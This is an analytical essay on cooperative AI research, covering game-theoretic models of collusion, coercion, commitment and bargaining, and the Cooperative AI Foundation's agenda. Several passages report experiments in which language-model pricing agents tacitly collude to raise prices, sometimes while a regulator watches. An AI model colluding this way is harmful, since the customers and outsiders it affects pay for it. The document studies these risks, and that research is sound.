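For the sellers this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which charging 8 counts as cooperation. Each earns more at 6 whatever the other charges, but both prefer 8 and 8 to 6 and 6. Keeping both prices at 8 is therefore a Pareto improvement for the two of them. But they gain 8 in total while their customers lose 28, so the change fails even the Kaldor-Hicks test once the customers are included.

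Prosocial agents would not help if they cared only about each other's principals. Two agents that maximised the sellers' combined profit would both charge 8. An agent that also gave customers equal weight, and could choose any price, would want to sell at cost, which is 2. Its principal would then earn nothing, so no firm would want such an agent. A planner may therefore do better to protect competition between loyal agents, which at least keeps the price down to 6.

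Dafoe and colleagues cited warnings that pricing software might collude without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer later found such behaviour in agents built on large language models (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024). Two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds, each instructed to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not tell the agents to collude or to avoid price wars, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers ran the experiment 42 times with GPT-4, using two wordings of the instructions, and both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. With the wording that repeated the importance of profit and didn't mention undercutting, total profits came close to a monopolist's. The findings also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

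*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the term "AI collusion" for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and points out that it may be hard to say that simple agents intend to collude. The agents in the pricing experiment did not need that intent to harm customers, who lost out because each agent served its own firm well.

Better communication can make this worse. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers' agents colluded more when they could message each other. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and not binding, may be more useful for cooperation than for coercion, because an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. But ignoring the channel protects only the agents who receive the messages, so it doesn't help a buyer when the sellers agree on a price among themselves.

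The second downside is that the four capabilities also make agents better at coercion, getting something from others through threats or force. Understanding what people want includes understanding where they are vulnerable. An agent that learns to make honest messages believable may also learn to make lies believable, and a device that makes promises binding can also make threats binding. Knowing how to design institutions can help someone manipulate them.

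*Cooperative AI* describes the same worry and still treats these skills as potentially dangerous, but argues that other AI developers are producing them anyway. It concludes that the field should study how to promote the beneficial uses while suppressing the harmful ones. That is a reasonable defence of the researchers, but it doesn't establish whether the world will be better off once such skills are common.

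The third downside is that much cooperation depends on coercion, so designers can't simply leave it out. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, which lets each party submit to punishment if it breaks its word. They also note that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill, since it gives learners a steady supply of suitable challenges. Researchers who train agents through such competition may find it hard to teach cooperation without also teaching coercion and competition.

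Punishment supports collusion for the same reason it supports contracts. In the pricing example, a seller that cuts its price from 8 to 6 gains 4 in the first round. If its rival then charges 6 forever, the seller loses 4 in every later round compared with continued collusion. Cutting the price doesn't pay if the seller values each round at least half as much as the one before.

Fish and colleagues found signs of a milder scheme. On average, their agents responded to a price cut by cutting their own prices, and this response faded over several rounds. The researchers also reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. That agent then set substantially higher prices, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation helped keep prices up.

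### The case for broadly shared skills

Dafoe and colleagues respond to these downsides with what they call the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial, which states that large and widely distributed increases in cooperative competence tend, on balance, to improve welfare broadly. If it is true, designers could serve the field's social purpose while taking agents' preferences as given, because they could expect society to gain from improving everyone's cooperative skills. The report offers two theoretical arguments for the hypothesis and one from history.

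The first is that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is only a second-order effect. If competence spreads widely, many people benefit directly, and Dafoe and colleagues find it plausible that these benefits will often outweigh the harm in aggregate. They admit that this depends on the social context. The argument also uses a looser standard than their description of cooperation, because an aggregate gain can leave some people worse off.

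The sellers in the pricing example harm outsiders more than they help themselves, but the hypothesis is about skills that everyone has. Suppose the customers also learn to organise, and offer the sellers 10 in total to keep both prices at 6. The sellers accept, because colluding would earn them only 8 more. The customers lose 10 instead of 28, and total welfare returns to its competitive level, as the argument implies. But total welfare is no higher than before anyone learned to cooperate, and the customers are 10 poorer because they are in effect paying the sellers not to collude. Even this result requires many customers to organise as effectively as two firms.

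The second argument is that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither gains much advantage over the other. But gains in cooperative skill add up, and people have an interest in helping others become better cooperators. Dafoe and colleagues say that coercive gains cancel most reliably when coercion merely moves wealth from one party to another.

Even then, coercion wastes resources. Suppose two parties can each extort 2 from the other, but each has to spend 0.5 on making threats and defending itself. The payments cancel, and each party is 0.5 worse off. If both double their spending to become twice as good at extortion, each loses 1.

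Chicken is a harder case for the argument, because equal gains in skill can leave both players worse off. If both drivers get equally good commitment devices and use them at the same moment, they crash, and each gets 0 instead of the 0.75 she could expect without them. A joint contract to swerve would give them 1 each, which supports the report's suggestion that multilateral commitments may favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. But this is a reason to develop only some commitment skills and be wary of others.

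For destructive capabilities, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence. They argue that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction because leaders who have them have become much less aggressive towards each other. The historical record is too short to support much confidence in this argument. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year for the 75 years from 1945 to 2020, the chance of avoiding one would still have been about 47 per cent. Elsewhere in their report, Dafoe and colleagues call the Cuban Missile Crisis a near catastrophe and note that diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process during the crisis.

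"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argues from history that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and individual animals formed colonies. In human history, tribes gave way to cities, then territorial states, then globalisation. But a structure can be effective without being good for its members or its neighbours. Dafoe and colleagues also think that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions. If so, a full account of how the transitions affected welfare would have to include the groups that lost.

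The biological examples are also poor evidence for mutual-gains agents. The cells of a body mostly share the same genes, so they have little to bargain over. They are more like agents with a common aim than like separate parties that have become better at negotiating.

### When the skills are uneven

All of these arguments assume that cooperative skills spread widely. If they don't, the people with better agents may take most of the gains. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested this on a small scale with a week-long market for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Its Claude models handled all the negotiations. *Project Deal*, the company's own account, lists whether stronger models would have an advantage as one of its questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that they negotiated better prices and that the people with weaker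 agents didn't notice they were losing out.

An uneven deal can still be a Pareto improvement. If a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $60, any price in between benefits both. Two equally skilled agents might settle on $50, while a stronger agent for the seller might get $58 and leave the buyer a gain of only $2. Both people still benefit at $58, so mutual gain alone doesn't prevent a very unequal split. The seller would also have little reason to help the buyer get a better agent, because she wants the buyer's agent to be skilled enough to find a deal but not better than hers at bargaining over the price. A buyer who doesn't know he is losing out is unlikely to look for a better agent himself.

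Unevenness can also protect outsiders if it makes collusion harder. Keppo and colleagues had agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 compete on price. Two patient agents with the same access to data reached prices about 22 per cent above the competitive level. When one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, they reached prices only 7 per cent above it. Giving that agent better information would have increased what Dafoe and colleagues call understanding, and customers would have paid more. Differences in model size gave customers no such protection. A larger and a smaller model still reached prices 21 per cent above the competitive level, with the larger one leading and the smaller one following.

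Dafoe and colleagues leave open how the distribution of power and competence affects the hypothesis. The question is still open, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, invites work on how asymmetries between agents' capabilities could affect cooperation. It also asks applicants to distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do.

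If skills remain uneven, the hypothesis doesn't justify leaving agents' behaviour entirely to their principals. One remedy is to give more people access to good agents, though this helps little against cartels whose victims can't organise. Regulators can also forbid certain kinds of cooperation, and designers can build agents that refuse to take part in them. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. In the double auctions, oversight could also curb collusion, but agents under urgent pressure could keep coordinating prices even with a regulator watching.

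## The 2020 workshop call, the Nature commentary and the foundation that followed

The founders of cooperative AI also described their aim in three much shorter texts: a call for workshop papers, a four-page commentary in *Nature* and the mission statement of a charity. The six people who wrote the commentary were all among the workshop's nine organisers, and four of them now sit on the charity's board.

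### The workshop call

The call predates the final draft of the long report, where Dafoe and colleagues reprint it as an appendix. It went to potential co-organisers from 4 June 2020 and appeared online on 1 September. The workshop took place at NeurIPS on 12 December.

The organisers wanted to give machines "the skills necessary to cooperate and to foster cooperation". Their list of skills nearly matches the four capabilities in the December report, but the fourth item is "devising and negotiating suitable bargains and institutions", which the report shortens to institutions. The word "bargains" fits agents that represent different people. Two agents that both maximise the total payoff share a goal, so they may need to coordinate but have nothing to bargain over.

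The organisers also wrote in the call that artificial agents "will often act on behalf of particular humans" and that what these agents do will matter to humans. They concluded that researchers need to study how machines can learn human preferences and how to integrate human norms and ethics into cooperative arrangements. An agent has to know its principal's preferences to represent her. The norms mainly protect other people, and the organisers place them in the arrangements between agents. For example, a marketplace's ban on lying binds every trader's agent without requiring any of them to care about the other traders.

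By December the authors had revised the sentence to say that machine agents "will impact other humans". The new wording makes it clearer that someone besides the principal is affected, but the authors don't ask the agent in either version to give those other people's welfare any weight of its own.

Near the end of the full call, the organisers raise a broader aim, asking how to "channel cooperative skills to most improve human welfare" and warning of exclusion, collusion and coercion. This is a task for researchers, who take the planner perspective. The shorter call on the workshop's NeurIPS page, *Cooperative AI*, omits this aim. It lists ten suggested paper topics, including bargaining agents, commitment problems and trust. None is about what agents should value, though the organisers said the list was not exhaustive. The talks ranged more widely. Gillian Hadfield spoke on the "normative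 infrastructure" of cooperation, and William Isaac of DeepMind asked whether cooperation could make AI and society fairer.

### The commentary at second hand

The *Nature* commentary followed in May 2021. This account of it is second-hand and relies mainly on Rohin Shah's newsletter summary and two notices from the University of Waterloo. Shah was well placed to understand the argument because he had given a short talk at the workshop and worked at DeepMind, as did several of the commentary's authors. He wrote the newsletter in a personal capacity.

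According to Shah, the authors argue that researchers should stop concentrating on autonomous systems in non-social environments. Shah, the University of Waterloo and a shorter Waterloo notice, *AI Institute Member, Kate Larson* (2021), all give the aim as "mutually beneficial joint action", so the phrase is probably the authors' own. Taken literally, it sets a stricter standard than "joint welfare". Sending one car permanently to the beach road raises the total payoff but does not benefit both passengers. A mutual-gains agent would meet the stricter standard more reliably than one that maximises the total.

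Shah divides the proposed work into three classes. In AI-AI cooperation, two systems have to work with each other, as in the card game Hanabi or the board game Diplomacy. AI-human cooperation requires a system to understand a person and work with them. In human-human cooperation, AI helps people cooperate with each other, for instance by translating between their languages. The Waterloo story has a similar list of research needs, covering cooperative games and complex social spaces, norms and behaviours, and social tools and infrastructure.

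These classes are defined by who is cooperating, which does little to determine whose welfare the AI should serve. Even the two games in the first class differ on this point. Hanabi players share a single score, so an agent loyal to one player also serves the others. In Diplomacy, players form alliances but compete to win, so an agent that cared equally about every player would be poorly suited to represent one of them.

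Shah's main example of the second class is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share the same payoff but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it. With one person, this is the "vertical" problem that the December report left largely to alignment research. Shah adds that when several people are involved, the system also has to understand norms and institutions.

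An agent can understand norms whether it aims to serve only its owner or to maximise the total benefit to everyone affected. Suppose a household robot can vacuum at seven in the morning or at noon. Its owner gets 3 from the early slot and 2 from the later one. Her flatmate, who sleeps late, loses 4 if the robot starts at seven and nothing if it waits. A robot that has learned only its owner's preferences starts at seven. One that maximises the sum waits until noon, because the total is then 2 instead of −1. But a robot that gives the flatmate no weight will also wait if the household has a rule against noise before eight, or if it can strike a deal, because the flatmate would gain 4 from the later slot and the owner needs only a little more than 1 to agree to it.

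Shah's guess that the AI would act for some human principal is his own opinion, not part of his summary, so it can't show that the authors pictured the agents that way.

The Waterloo story suggests the opposite. It says that AI researchers will need to work with psychologists, lawyers, economists and others to develop AI that "aligns fairly with human intentions, preferences and values". "Fairly" suggests that a system should take several people's interests into account, since the question of fairness between people doesn't arise if it serves only one. "Alignment" can also mean more than serving a principal. Lewis Hammond and his co-authors note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some writers use it for AI that does what is good or beneficial. If the commentary meant alignment in this sense, it had moved some way from the December report towards agents that care about everyone.

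One adverb in a university news story is weak evidence for that. The writer may have been paraphrasing, and even a close paraphrase could refer to fairness in how society governs AI rather than in an agent's objective. Only the text of the commentary could show where the word comes from, whether "mutually beneficial" includes people outside the deal, and whether the authors mention principals at all. The accounts do support the narrower claim that the authors wanted AI that helps the parties to an interaction reach outcomes good for all of them.

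Shah also had doubts about the method. He reported that, for cooperation between AI systems, the authors favoured multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by interacting with one another. He thought it might be better to train a large language model first and then fine-tune it to be cooperative "using human judgments". Fine-tuning this way would make the question of aims more pressing, because the judges need a standard. A judge who rewards good deals for the user trains a different agent from one who rewards even-handedness, although both may believe they are rewarding cooperation.

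### The foundation and its mission

The commentary also announced a new charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation. Its archived launch page describes a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research and a mission to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all of humanity". The foundation's prospective trustees included Dafoe, Hadfield, Eric Horvitz and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. Thore Graepel and Jesse Clifton have since joined the board, so both founding agendas now have authors on it.

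The Cooperative AI Foundation has since shortened the last phrase of its mission to "for the benefit of all" and calls this its fundamental concern, explaining that some advances in cooperative AI may not benefit everyone. On this view, the interests of customers who pay more because two sellers' agents have colluded do count. In its 2024 strategy, the foundation therefore says it wants to understand and "control" cooperation. It avoided the word "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable.

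The mission identifies whom the charity wants to help but not what agents should aim at, since a charity can pursue everyone's benefit by funding work on agents that each serve one client. The foundation's official definition of cooperative intelligence is more relevant, but it is cautious and doesn't mention the agent's goals. It refers to "the skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines, or organisations", and the foundation adds that researchers still have to work out exactly what these skills are.

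When explaining which skills it wants to fund, the foundation counts capabilities as cooperative if they increase social welfare in a wide range of environments, and contrasts them with dual-use ones that also help with deception or manipulation. This criterion concerns a skill's effects, so an agent with no interest in social welfare could still have a skill that meets it. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, has a different emphasis in the abstract of his talk *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, where he describes better cooperative intelligence as improving agents' ability to increase the joint welfare of "humans, machines, and groups thereof".

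### Goals and social welfare in one definition

*Cooperative AI: three things that confused me as a beginner*, quoted earlier, gives the definition that explicitly joins an agent's goals to social welfare. Under this definition, an agent should achieve its goals and promote social welfare together, in a wide range of environments and with a wide range of other agents. The author works at the foundation but presents the post as a quick personal write-up, and thought this definition the most useful of the many in circulation.

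The three agents from the Prisoner's Dilemma show what this definition requires. Suppose each meets a population in which some partners always cooperate, some always defect, and the rest are selfish and cooperate only in response to a believable promise. The table gives average payoffs for two such populations, assuming that the agent that maximises the sum can't make promises and so always cooperates.

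| Agent | Equal thirds: own principal | Equal thirds: both principals | Half defectors, a quarter each of the others: own principal | Half defectors, a quarter each of the others: both principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the sum | 0 | 1.33 | −0.125 | 1.25 |
| Maximises its principal's payoff | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Holds to a conditional commitment | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.5 | 1 |

The definition seems well suited to the first population, where the agent with the conditional commitment is the natural choice. It produces as much total welfare as the unconditional cooperator and does much better for its own principal. In the second population the two criteria conflict, because the unconditional cooperator now produces more total welfare but leaves its principal worse off than if nobody had cooperated. The definition doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

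The phrase "its goals" also leaves the old ambiguity in the definition. If it means the agent's own goals, then an agent that maximises the sum has the sum as its goal. In the second population, it achieves that goal better than the other two would and also promotes social welfare. Under a literal reading of the definition, it is therefore the most cooperatively intelligent of the three, at its principal's expense. If "its goals" means the principal's goals, the same agent comes last on the first criterion. The definition requires goals and welfare to go together without specifying whose goals they are or which should take priority when they conflict.

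### Altruists that nobody would deploy

The foundation is more decisive when it tells applicants what to study. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* lists tendencies including spite, vengefulness and valuing a particular concept of fairness. The foundation wants applicants to distinguish cooperativeness from "pure altruism", and gives an agent that always cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemmas as an example of an exploitable altruist. It wants propensities that lead an agent to mutually beneficial outcomes even when some of the other agents try to exploit it.

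This rules out the top row of the table. The foundation objects that few people would deploy such an agent, not that a prosocial aim is wrong in itself. *Cooperative Agents*, a section of the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory course, presents the same point to students as a choice between an assistant that always prioritises the common good and one that prioritises what is best for its user. It suggests that most people and companies would want the second, which would negotiate good deals for them.

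If two firms each choose between an agent that maximises the sum of their payoffs and one that maximises its own firm's payoff, the firms themselves face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm does better with the selfish agent whatever the other deploys, though both would be better off if neither used one. The course covers the same problem in an exercise on why AI companies would avoid training their agents to dislike inequality "without external pressure and cross company agreements". Developers may therefore need commitments and institutions of their own before they can build prosocial agents without putting themselves at a disadvantage.

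The argument is strongest against unconditional cooperators. An agent that maximises the payoff of the worse-off principal defects if it foresees defection, so it would pass the foundation's test in this game. But it can still be a poor choice for its user. In the earlier bicycle sale, a fair-minded agent for the seller might insist on $50 even if it could get $58. Nobody has exploited the agent, but the seller gets $8 less than she would with an equally skilled loyal agent. Judging agents by whether people will deploy them therefore counts against fairness as well as altruism, though with less force. Some users may accept the loss, for instance if a reputation for fairness brings them more trade.

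The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding rules also favour work on agents with different objectives. *Research Grants 2025* states that the most important cooperation failures occur between such agents, and generally excludes projects on aligning one artificial agent with one human. This keeps the December report's division between cooperation and alignment research. However, the foundation now lists that report's main illustration, coordination between autonomous vehicles, as an example of work that is too narrow.

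### The 2025 report on multi-agent risks

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is the foundation's first technical report, though it does not necessarily represent the foundation's views. Hammond is the lead author, and the many contributors include Clifton, Hughes, Leibo, Larson and Hadfield. Its account of the relation between alignment and cooperation closely follows the founding report's. It calls for safety researchers to put more effort into ensuring that AI systems can reach jointly beneficial outcomes "on behalf of their principals".

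They also classify failures by the agents' objectives. Agents with the same objective can miscoordinate, while agents with different objectives can end up in conflict. The third category is collusion. If every designer built agents that maximised the same total, conflict in this sense would disappear, but miscoordination would remain.

The demonstration of miscoordination uses two language models based on GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. One was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both aimed to let the vehicle through, and more concern for its passengers would not have helped either predict which way the other would turn.

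The authors are more open to prosocial design than the founding report was. They write that designers may want to give agents cooperative "dispositions" as well as capabilities, and they cite experiments in which agents cooperated more when they cared more about future rewards or disliked inequality. These are quite different changes, because a patient agent can cooperate solely to protect its own principal's future gains, whereas an agent that dislikes inequality gives weight to how others fare.

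They caution that it may be unrealistic to assume designers can always adjust agents' objectives, and that a remedy that depends on doing so is unlikely to help when self-interested developers build their agents independently. In their discussion of shared resources, a footnote defines "welfare" as how far a group of agents achieve their respective objectives, not as wellbeing. When agents are prosocial, this measure can differ from how well the people they act for do. If an agent that maximises the sum of payoffs meets a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its objective scores 1 and the defector's scores 1.5, so the agents' total is 2.5 while their principals have only 1 between them.

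The authors consider it more feasible to change the training data or training process to reduce tendencies that lead to conflict, such as vengefulness or a habit of seeing every situation as zero-sum. If an agent that has lost a one-off negotiation spends one unit of its principal's money to make the other side lose three, removing that habit leaves both principals better off. A designer of loyal agents therefore has as much reason to remove it as a designer of prosocial ones. The case is less clear when the parties will meet again, because the prospect of retaliation may be what keeps them both cooperating. In its advice to applicants, the foundation likewise uses punitiveness as its example of a propensity that can promote cooperation in one context and conflict in another.

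## The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda: peaceful bargaining between agents with their own goals

The stakes in Clifton's agenda are much higher than in traffic. It is about transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He uses "cooperation failure" to mean a potentially catastrophic inefficiency in interactions among actors with such AI, such as destructive conflict, coercion, or social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. This focus on disasters fits CLR's concern with suffering on a vast scale.

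An outcome is inefficient if a Pareto improvement on it was available. If two countries fight over a territory and then divide it as they could have done beforehand, both have lost by the standard of their own goals. Clifton can therefore call their war a failure without deciding whose cause was better. Coercion fits the definition less well. He argues that carrying out a threat is wasteful because it usually harms the threatener too. But if the victim gives in at once, the threatener takes the victim's wealth and nothing need be destroyed.

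The actors may be people with narrow but powerful tools, or AI agents with expansive goals. Clifton also asks whether AI systems aligned with humans could cooperate with misaligned ones, which have goals nobody intended. A misaligned system might not care about people's welfare, so any cooperation with it would have to serve its own goals.

### Why rational parties fight

War costs both sides something, so in principle there should be a settlement that both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon offered three explanations of why rational states fight anyway, and Clifton adopts them as his starting point:

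- The parties can't credibly commit to the terms of a settlement.
- Each has private information about its chances of winning, and has reason to misrepresent it.
- The stakes are indivisible, and the parties can't make up for that with side payments.

None of these obstacles is a lack of goodwill, and a remedy for any of them can leave the parties' goals as they were.

Clifton argues that indivisible stakes are the least plausible explanation, using an example from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose two countries each want a territory worth 100 that they can't divide. The stronger country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, which would cost each country 20. If both fight, the stronger one expects 40 (60 − 20) and the weaker one 20 (40 − 20). Surrender brings 0, so each does better by fighting whatever the other does.

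If both countries trust a simulator of the war, they can let it draw a winner, with a 60 per cent chance for the stronger country, and give the winner the whole territory. The stronger country then expects 60 and the weaker one 40, so each gains the 20 that the war would have cost it. The draw also preserves the balance of power, because it favours the stronger country as much as a real war would. An agent that maximised the countries' total payoff would be indifferent between the draw and surrendering the territory outright, since the total is 100 either way.

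The other two explanations are harder to dismiss. In the same example, the country that loses the draw gets nothing, but could still expect 40 from a real war if it is the stronger country, or 20 if it is the weaker. It has reason to break the agreement unless something binds it. Private information can prevent the agreement altogether. If the weaker country has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent, it expects 50 from a war and only 40 from the draw, so it prefers the war. It could say so and ask for better odds, but a country without a weapon would make the same claim if it expected to be believed.

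The solution to indivisible stakes in Powell's example therefore works only for parties who can make binding commitments. If the countries could divide the territory 60 to 40, neither would later gain by attacking, since war would bring them only 40 and 20, respectively. Indivisible stakes are still a problem because they make commitment more important.

### Bargains that both sides must prefer

Clifton calls his proposed solutions "peaceful bargaining strategies". They have to avoid destructive conflict, and rational agents have to prefer them to strategies that lead to it. The second condition is the best evidence in the agenda that he has mutual-gains agents in mind, because a strategy that appeals only to agents who care about the other side would not meet it.

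Such a strategy doesn't always exist. Clifton reports a result by Fey and Ramsay about two parties who each know their own strength but not the other's. In their model, a settlement that always prevents war is possible only if war is costly enough, because the settlement must give even the strongest possible version of each party as much as it would expect from fighting.

For example, suppose two countries dispute a divisible territory worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country beats a weak one 80 per cent of the time, and evenly matched countries each win half the time. A strong country that doesn't know its rival's strength therefore expects to win 65 per cent of the time. If war costs each side 20, a strong country expects a net 45 from fighting, so both sides would accept an even split. If war costs each side only 10, a strong country expects a net 55,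 so two strong countries would together need 110 to keep the peace, which is more than the territory is worth. Offering less to weak countries wouldn't help, because they could pose as strong ones.

Even this calculation assumes that the parties agree on the probabilities. If they don't, they could ask a trusted third party to estimate them, but then they have to agree on whom to trust. Clifton worries that each step like this may create another bargaining problem.

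He isn't confident that AI systems will use peaceful strategies by default, even where these exist. Human overseers may dictate how their systems bargain, and he doesn't expect people to usually bargain rationally. Training that resembles evolution could also give AI systems human-like habits, such as punishing unfairness even when this leaves them worse off. Even rational agents may fail to coordinate on one agreement when several would be better than conflict.

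### Careful commitments

Clifton models this last difficulty as a game of Chicken. Two agents want the same prize, and each can commit to carrying out a threat unless the other gives up the prize. Committing corresponds to driving straight ahead, and not committing corresponds to yielding. In his version, both get 0 if both yield. If only one yields, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither yields, each gets −10.

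In the equilibrium in which both agents randomise, each yields with probability 0.9. Against such an opponent, yielding has an expected payoff of −0.1 (a one-in-ten chance of −1). Driving straight has the same expected payoff (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10), so neither agent can do better by changing its strategy. They crash 1 per cent of the time, which would be hard to tolerate if a crash represented a war between powerful AI systems.

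Each agent also has reason to commit before the other does. Clifton is concerned about such "commitment races", and thinks transparency can both help and hurt. A country that monitors its rival closely may notice preparations for a doomsday device in time to avoid making a clashing commitment of its own. But transparency also makes aggressive commitments more useful, since a driver who throws out her steering wheel gains nothing unless the other driver sees her do it.

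As a remedy, he suggests a more careful commitment, in which each agent binds itself to carry out its threat only if the other refuses a particular division of the prize. Because both agents keep their threats, neither can take advantage of the other, but they no longer have to fight if both name the same division. An agent will prefer this arrangement if its share is worth more than it expected from the original game.

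It is hard to know what to expect from the original game. Clifton suggests using the randomised equilibrium, which gives each agent −0.1. If the agents divide the prize without a fight and their payoffs add up to 0, both do better than that only if each gets between −0.1 and 0.1. An agent that expects its opponent to yield would reject any division in this narrow range, because it expects to get 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that both players in Chicken may be this optimistic, in which case no agreed outcome looks like an improvement to both. Players may also pretend to be optimistic to get a better deal.

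The agents also need the same idea of a reasonable division. Suppose two companies' agents bargain over 100 units of computing power, of which the second company can use at most 60, and neither company expects anything if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives each company 50 units, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them 62.5 and 37.5, in proportion to the most each could gain, 100 and 60. If the first company's agent insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky share and the second's on its Nash share, each demand follows a respected theory of bargaining, but together they total 112.5 units, and both agents carry out their threats.

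Clifton admits that the mechanism is brittle for this reason, and that slightly different estimates of the payoffs would also break it. He suggests that agents could commit to a more robust procedure, such as taking turns making offers, rather than to a single take-it-or-leave-it division, though they would still have to agree on the procedure.

### Surrogate goals

His other main proposal, which he credits to Tobias Baumann, is meant to make threats harmless when agents do make them. The target of a threat adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal that a threatener can attack without harming anything the target really values.

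Suppose a criminal threatens to destroy a company's customer records unless the company pays. The company could deploy an agent that acts as if it valued a worthless archive as much as the records. The company must also make the archive slightly easier to attack. The table applies Clifton's payoffs to this example.

| What happens | Company | Company's agent | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
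| Threat to the records, agent pays | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Threat to the records, agent refuses | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Threat to the archive, agent pays | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Threat to the archive, agent refuses | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

Without the surrogate goal, only the first three rows apply. There are two kinds of stable outcome. Either the criminal makes the threat and the company pays, or the company is known to refuse and the criminal makes no threat. But each side may be hoping for a different outcome, in which case the criminal threatens, the company refuses, and both lose.

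A criminal who hasn't committed to carrying out his threat would have no reason to spend 2 on destroying the records after the company refuses, since it would be too late to change the company's mind. Clifton's game therefore assumes that the criminal can make his threats credible. He might do so by committing in advance or by building a reputation over repeated threats.

Once the company adds the surrogate goal, the criminal does at least as well by threatening the archive. He still gets 5 if the agent pays, and he loses 1.9 instead of 2 if it refuses. The agent still chooses between payoffs of −5 and −10, so it should be just as likely to pay as before. Only the company's own payoff changes much. If the agent refuses one demand in five, the company's expected payoff from a threat rises from −6 to −4, while the criminal's rises from 3.6 to 3.62.

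The designer has changed the agent's goals, which isn't necessary for the loyal agents elsewhere in these agendas. But the agent still gives no weight to the criminal's welfare. He gets a small gain so that he will choose the harmless target. An agent that maximised the sum of the two payoffs would instead pay every time, because paying keeps the total at 0 while refusing a threat to the records lowers it to −12. A criminal who knew this could collect 5 each time he made that threat.

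Because the company doesn't mind losing the archive, it will be tempted to cheat by having the agent refuse every demand that involves the archive. If the criminal expects this, he will threaten the records instead. The surrogate goal works only if he believes that the agent will respond to both threats in the same way. Clifton mentions zero-knowledge proofs as one way to convince the criminal. These are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could use them to prove what the agent's goal is without revealing how the agent will respond to a threat.

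Surrogate goals could also encourage more threats. Threatening the records is worthwhile if the agent pays more than about 28.6 per cent of the time, while for the archive the threshold is about 27.5 per cent. This difference is small, but an agent that has come to value the archive may want to protect it with another surrogate, and so on. If each new surrogate lowered the criminal's cost by another 0.1, the cost would fall to 1 after ten steps. Threats would then be worthwhile against any agent that paid more than one time in six. Clifton lists this possible regress among the unsolved problems, along with how to train an agent to adopt a suitable surrogate goal.

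### Safe Pareto improvements

Clifton based this part of the agenda on notes by Caspar Oesterheld, who then developed a more general theory with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), they consider principals who trust their representatives' judgement more than their own and can't predict how the representatives will play. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would have.

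In their main example, oil is found in a desert between two countries, and each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. A commission can send the army or only the country's leader, and in either case it can demand the desert or refrain. A country with an army always beats one without, so by default both commissions send armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

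The parliaments can agree to forbid armies and tell their commissions to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as the war. The table shows what changes, with the first country's payoff first in each cell.

| Demands | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on without armies | Countries' real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
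| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions act on the same numbers as before, so they should make demands exactly as often as they would have with armies. The only difference is that two clashing demands now bring each country 1 instead of −3. If the commissions randomise as in the symmetric equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know this probability, because the new instructions can't leave either country worse off however often the commissions make demands.

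This conclusion depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options or the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the assumptions are consistent by imagining representatives who look up every game in a rulebook that contains each basic structure only once.

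One objection is that names and settings influence people. A commission may fear a meeting between two politicians less than a war, even if its contract penalises both equally. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters, but they don't formalise this and assume that no such context is present. They also assume that the representatives have no conflicting interests of their own and can't make further commitments once play begins.

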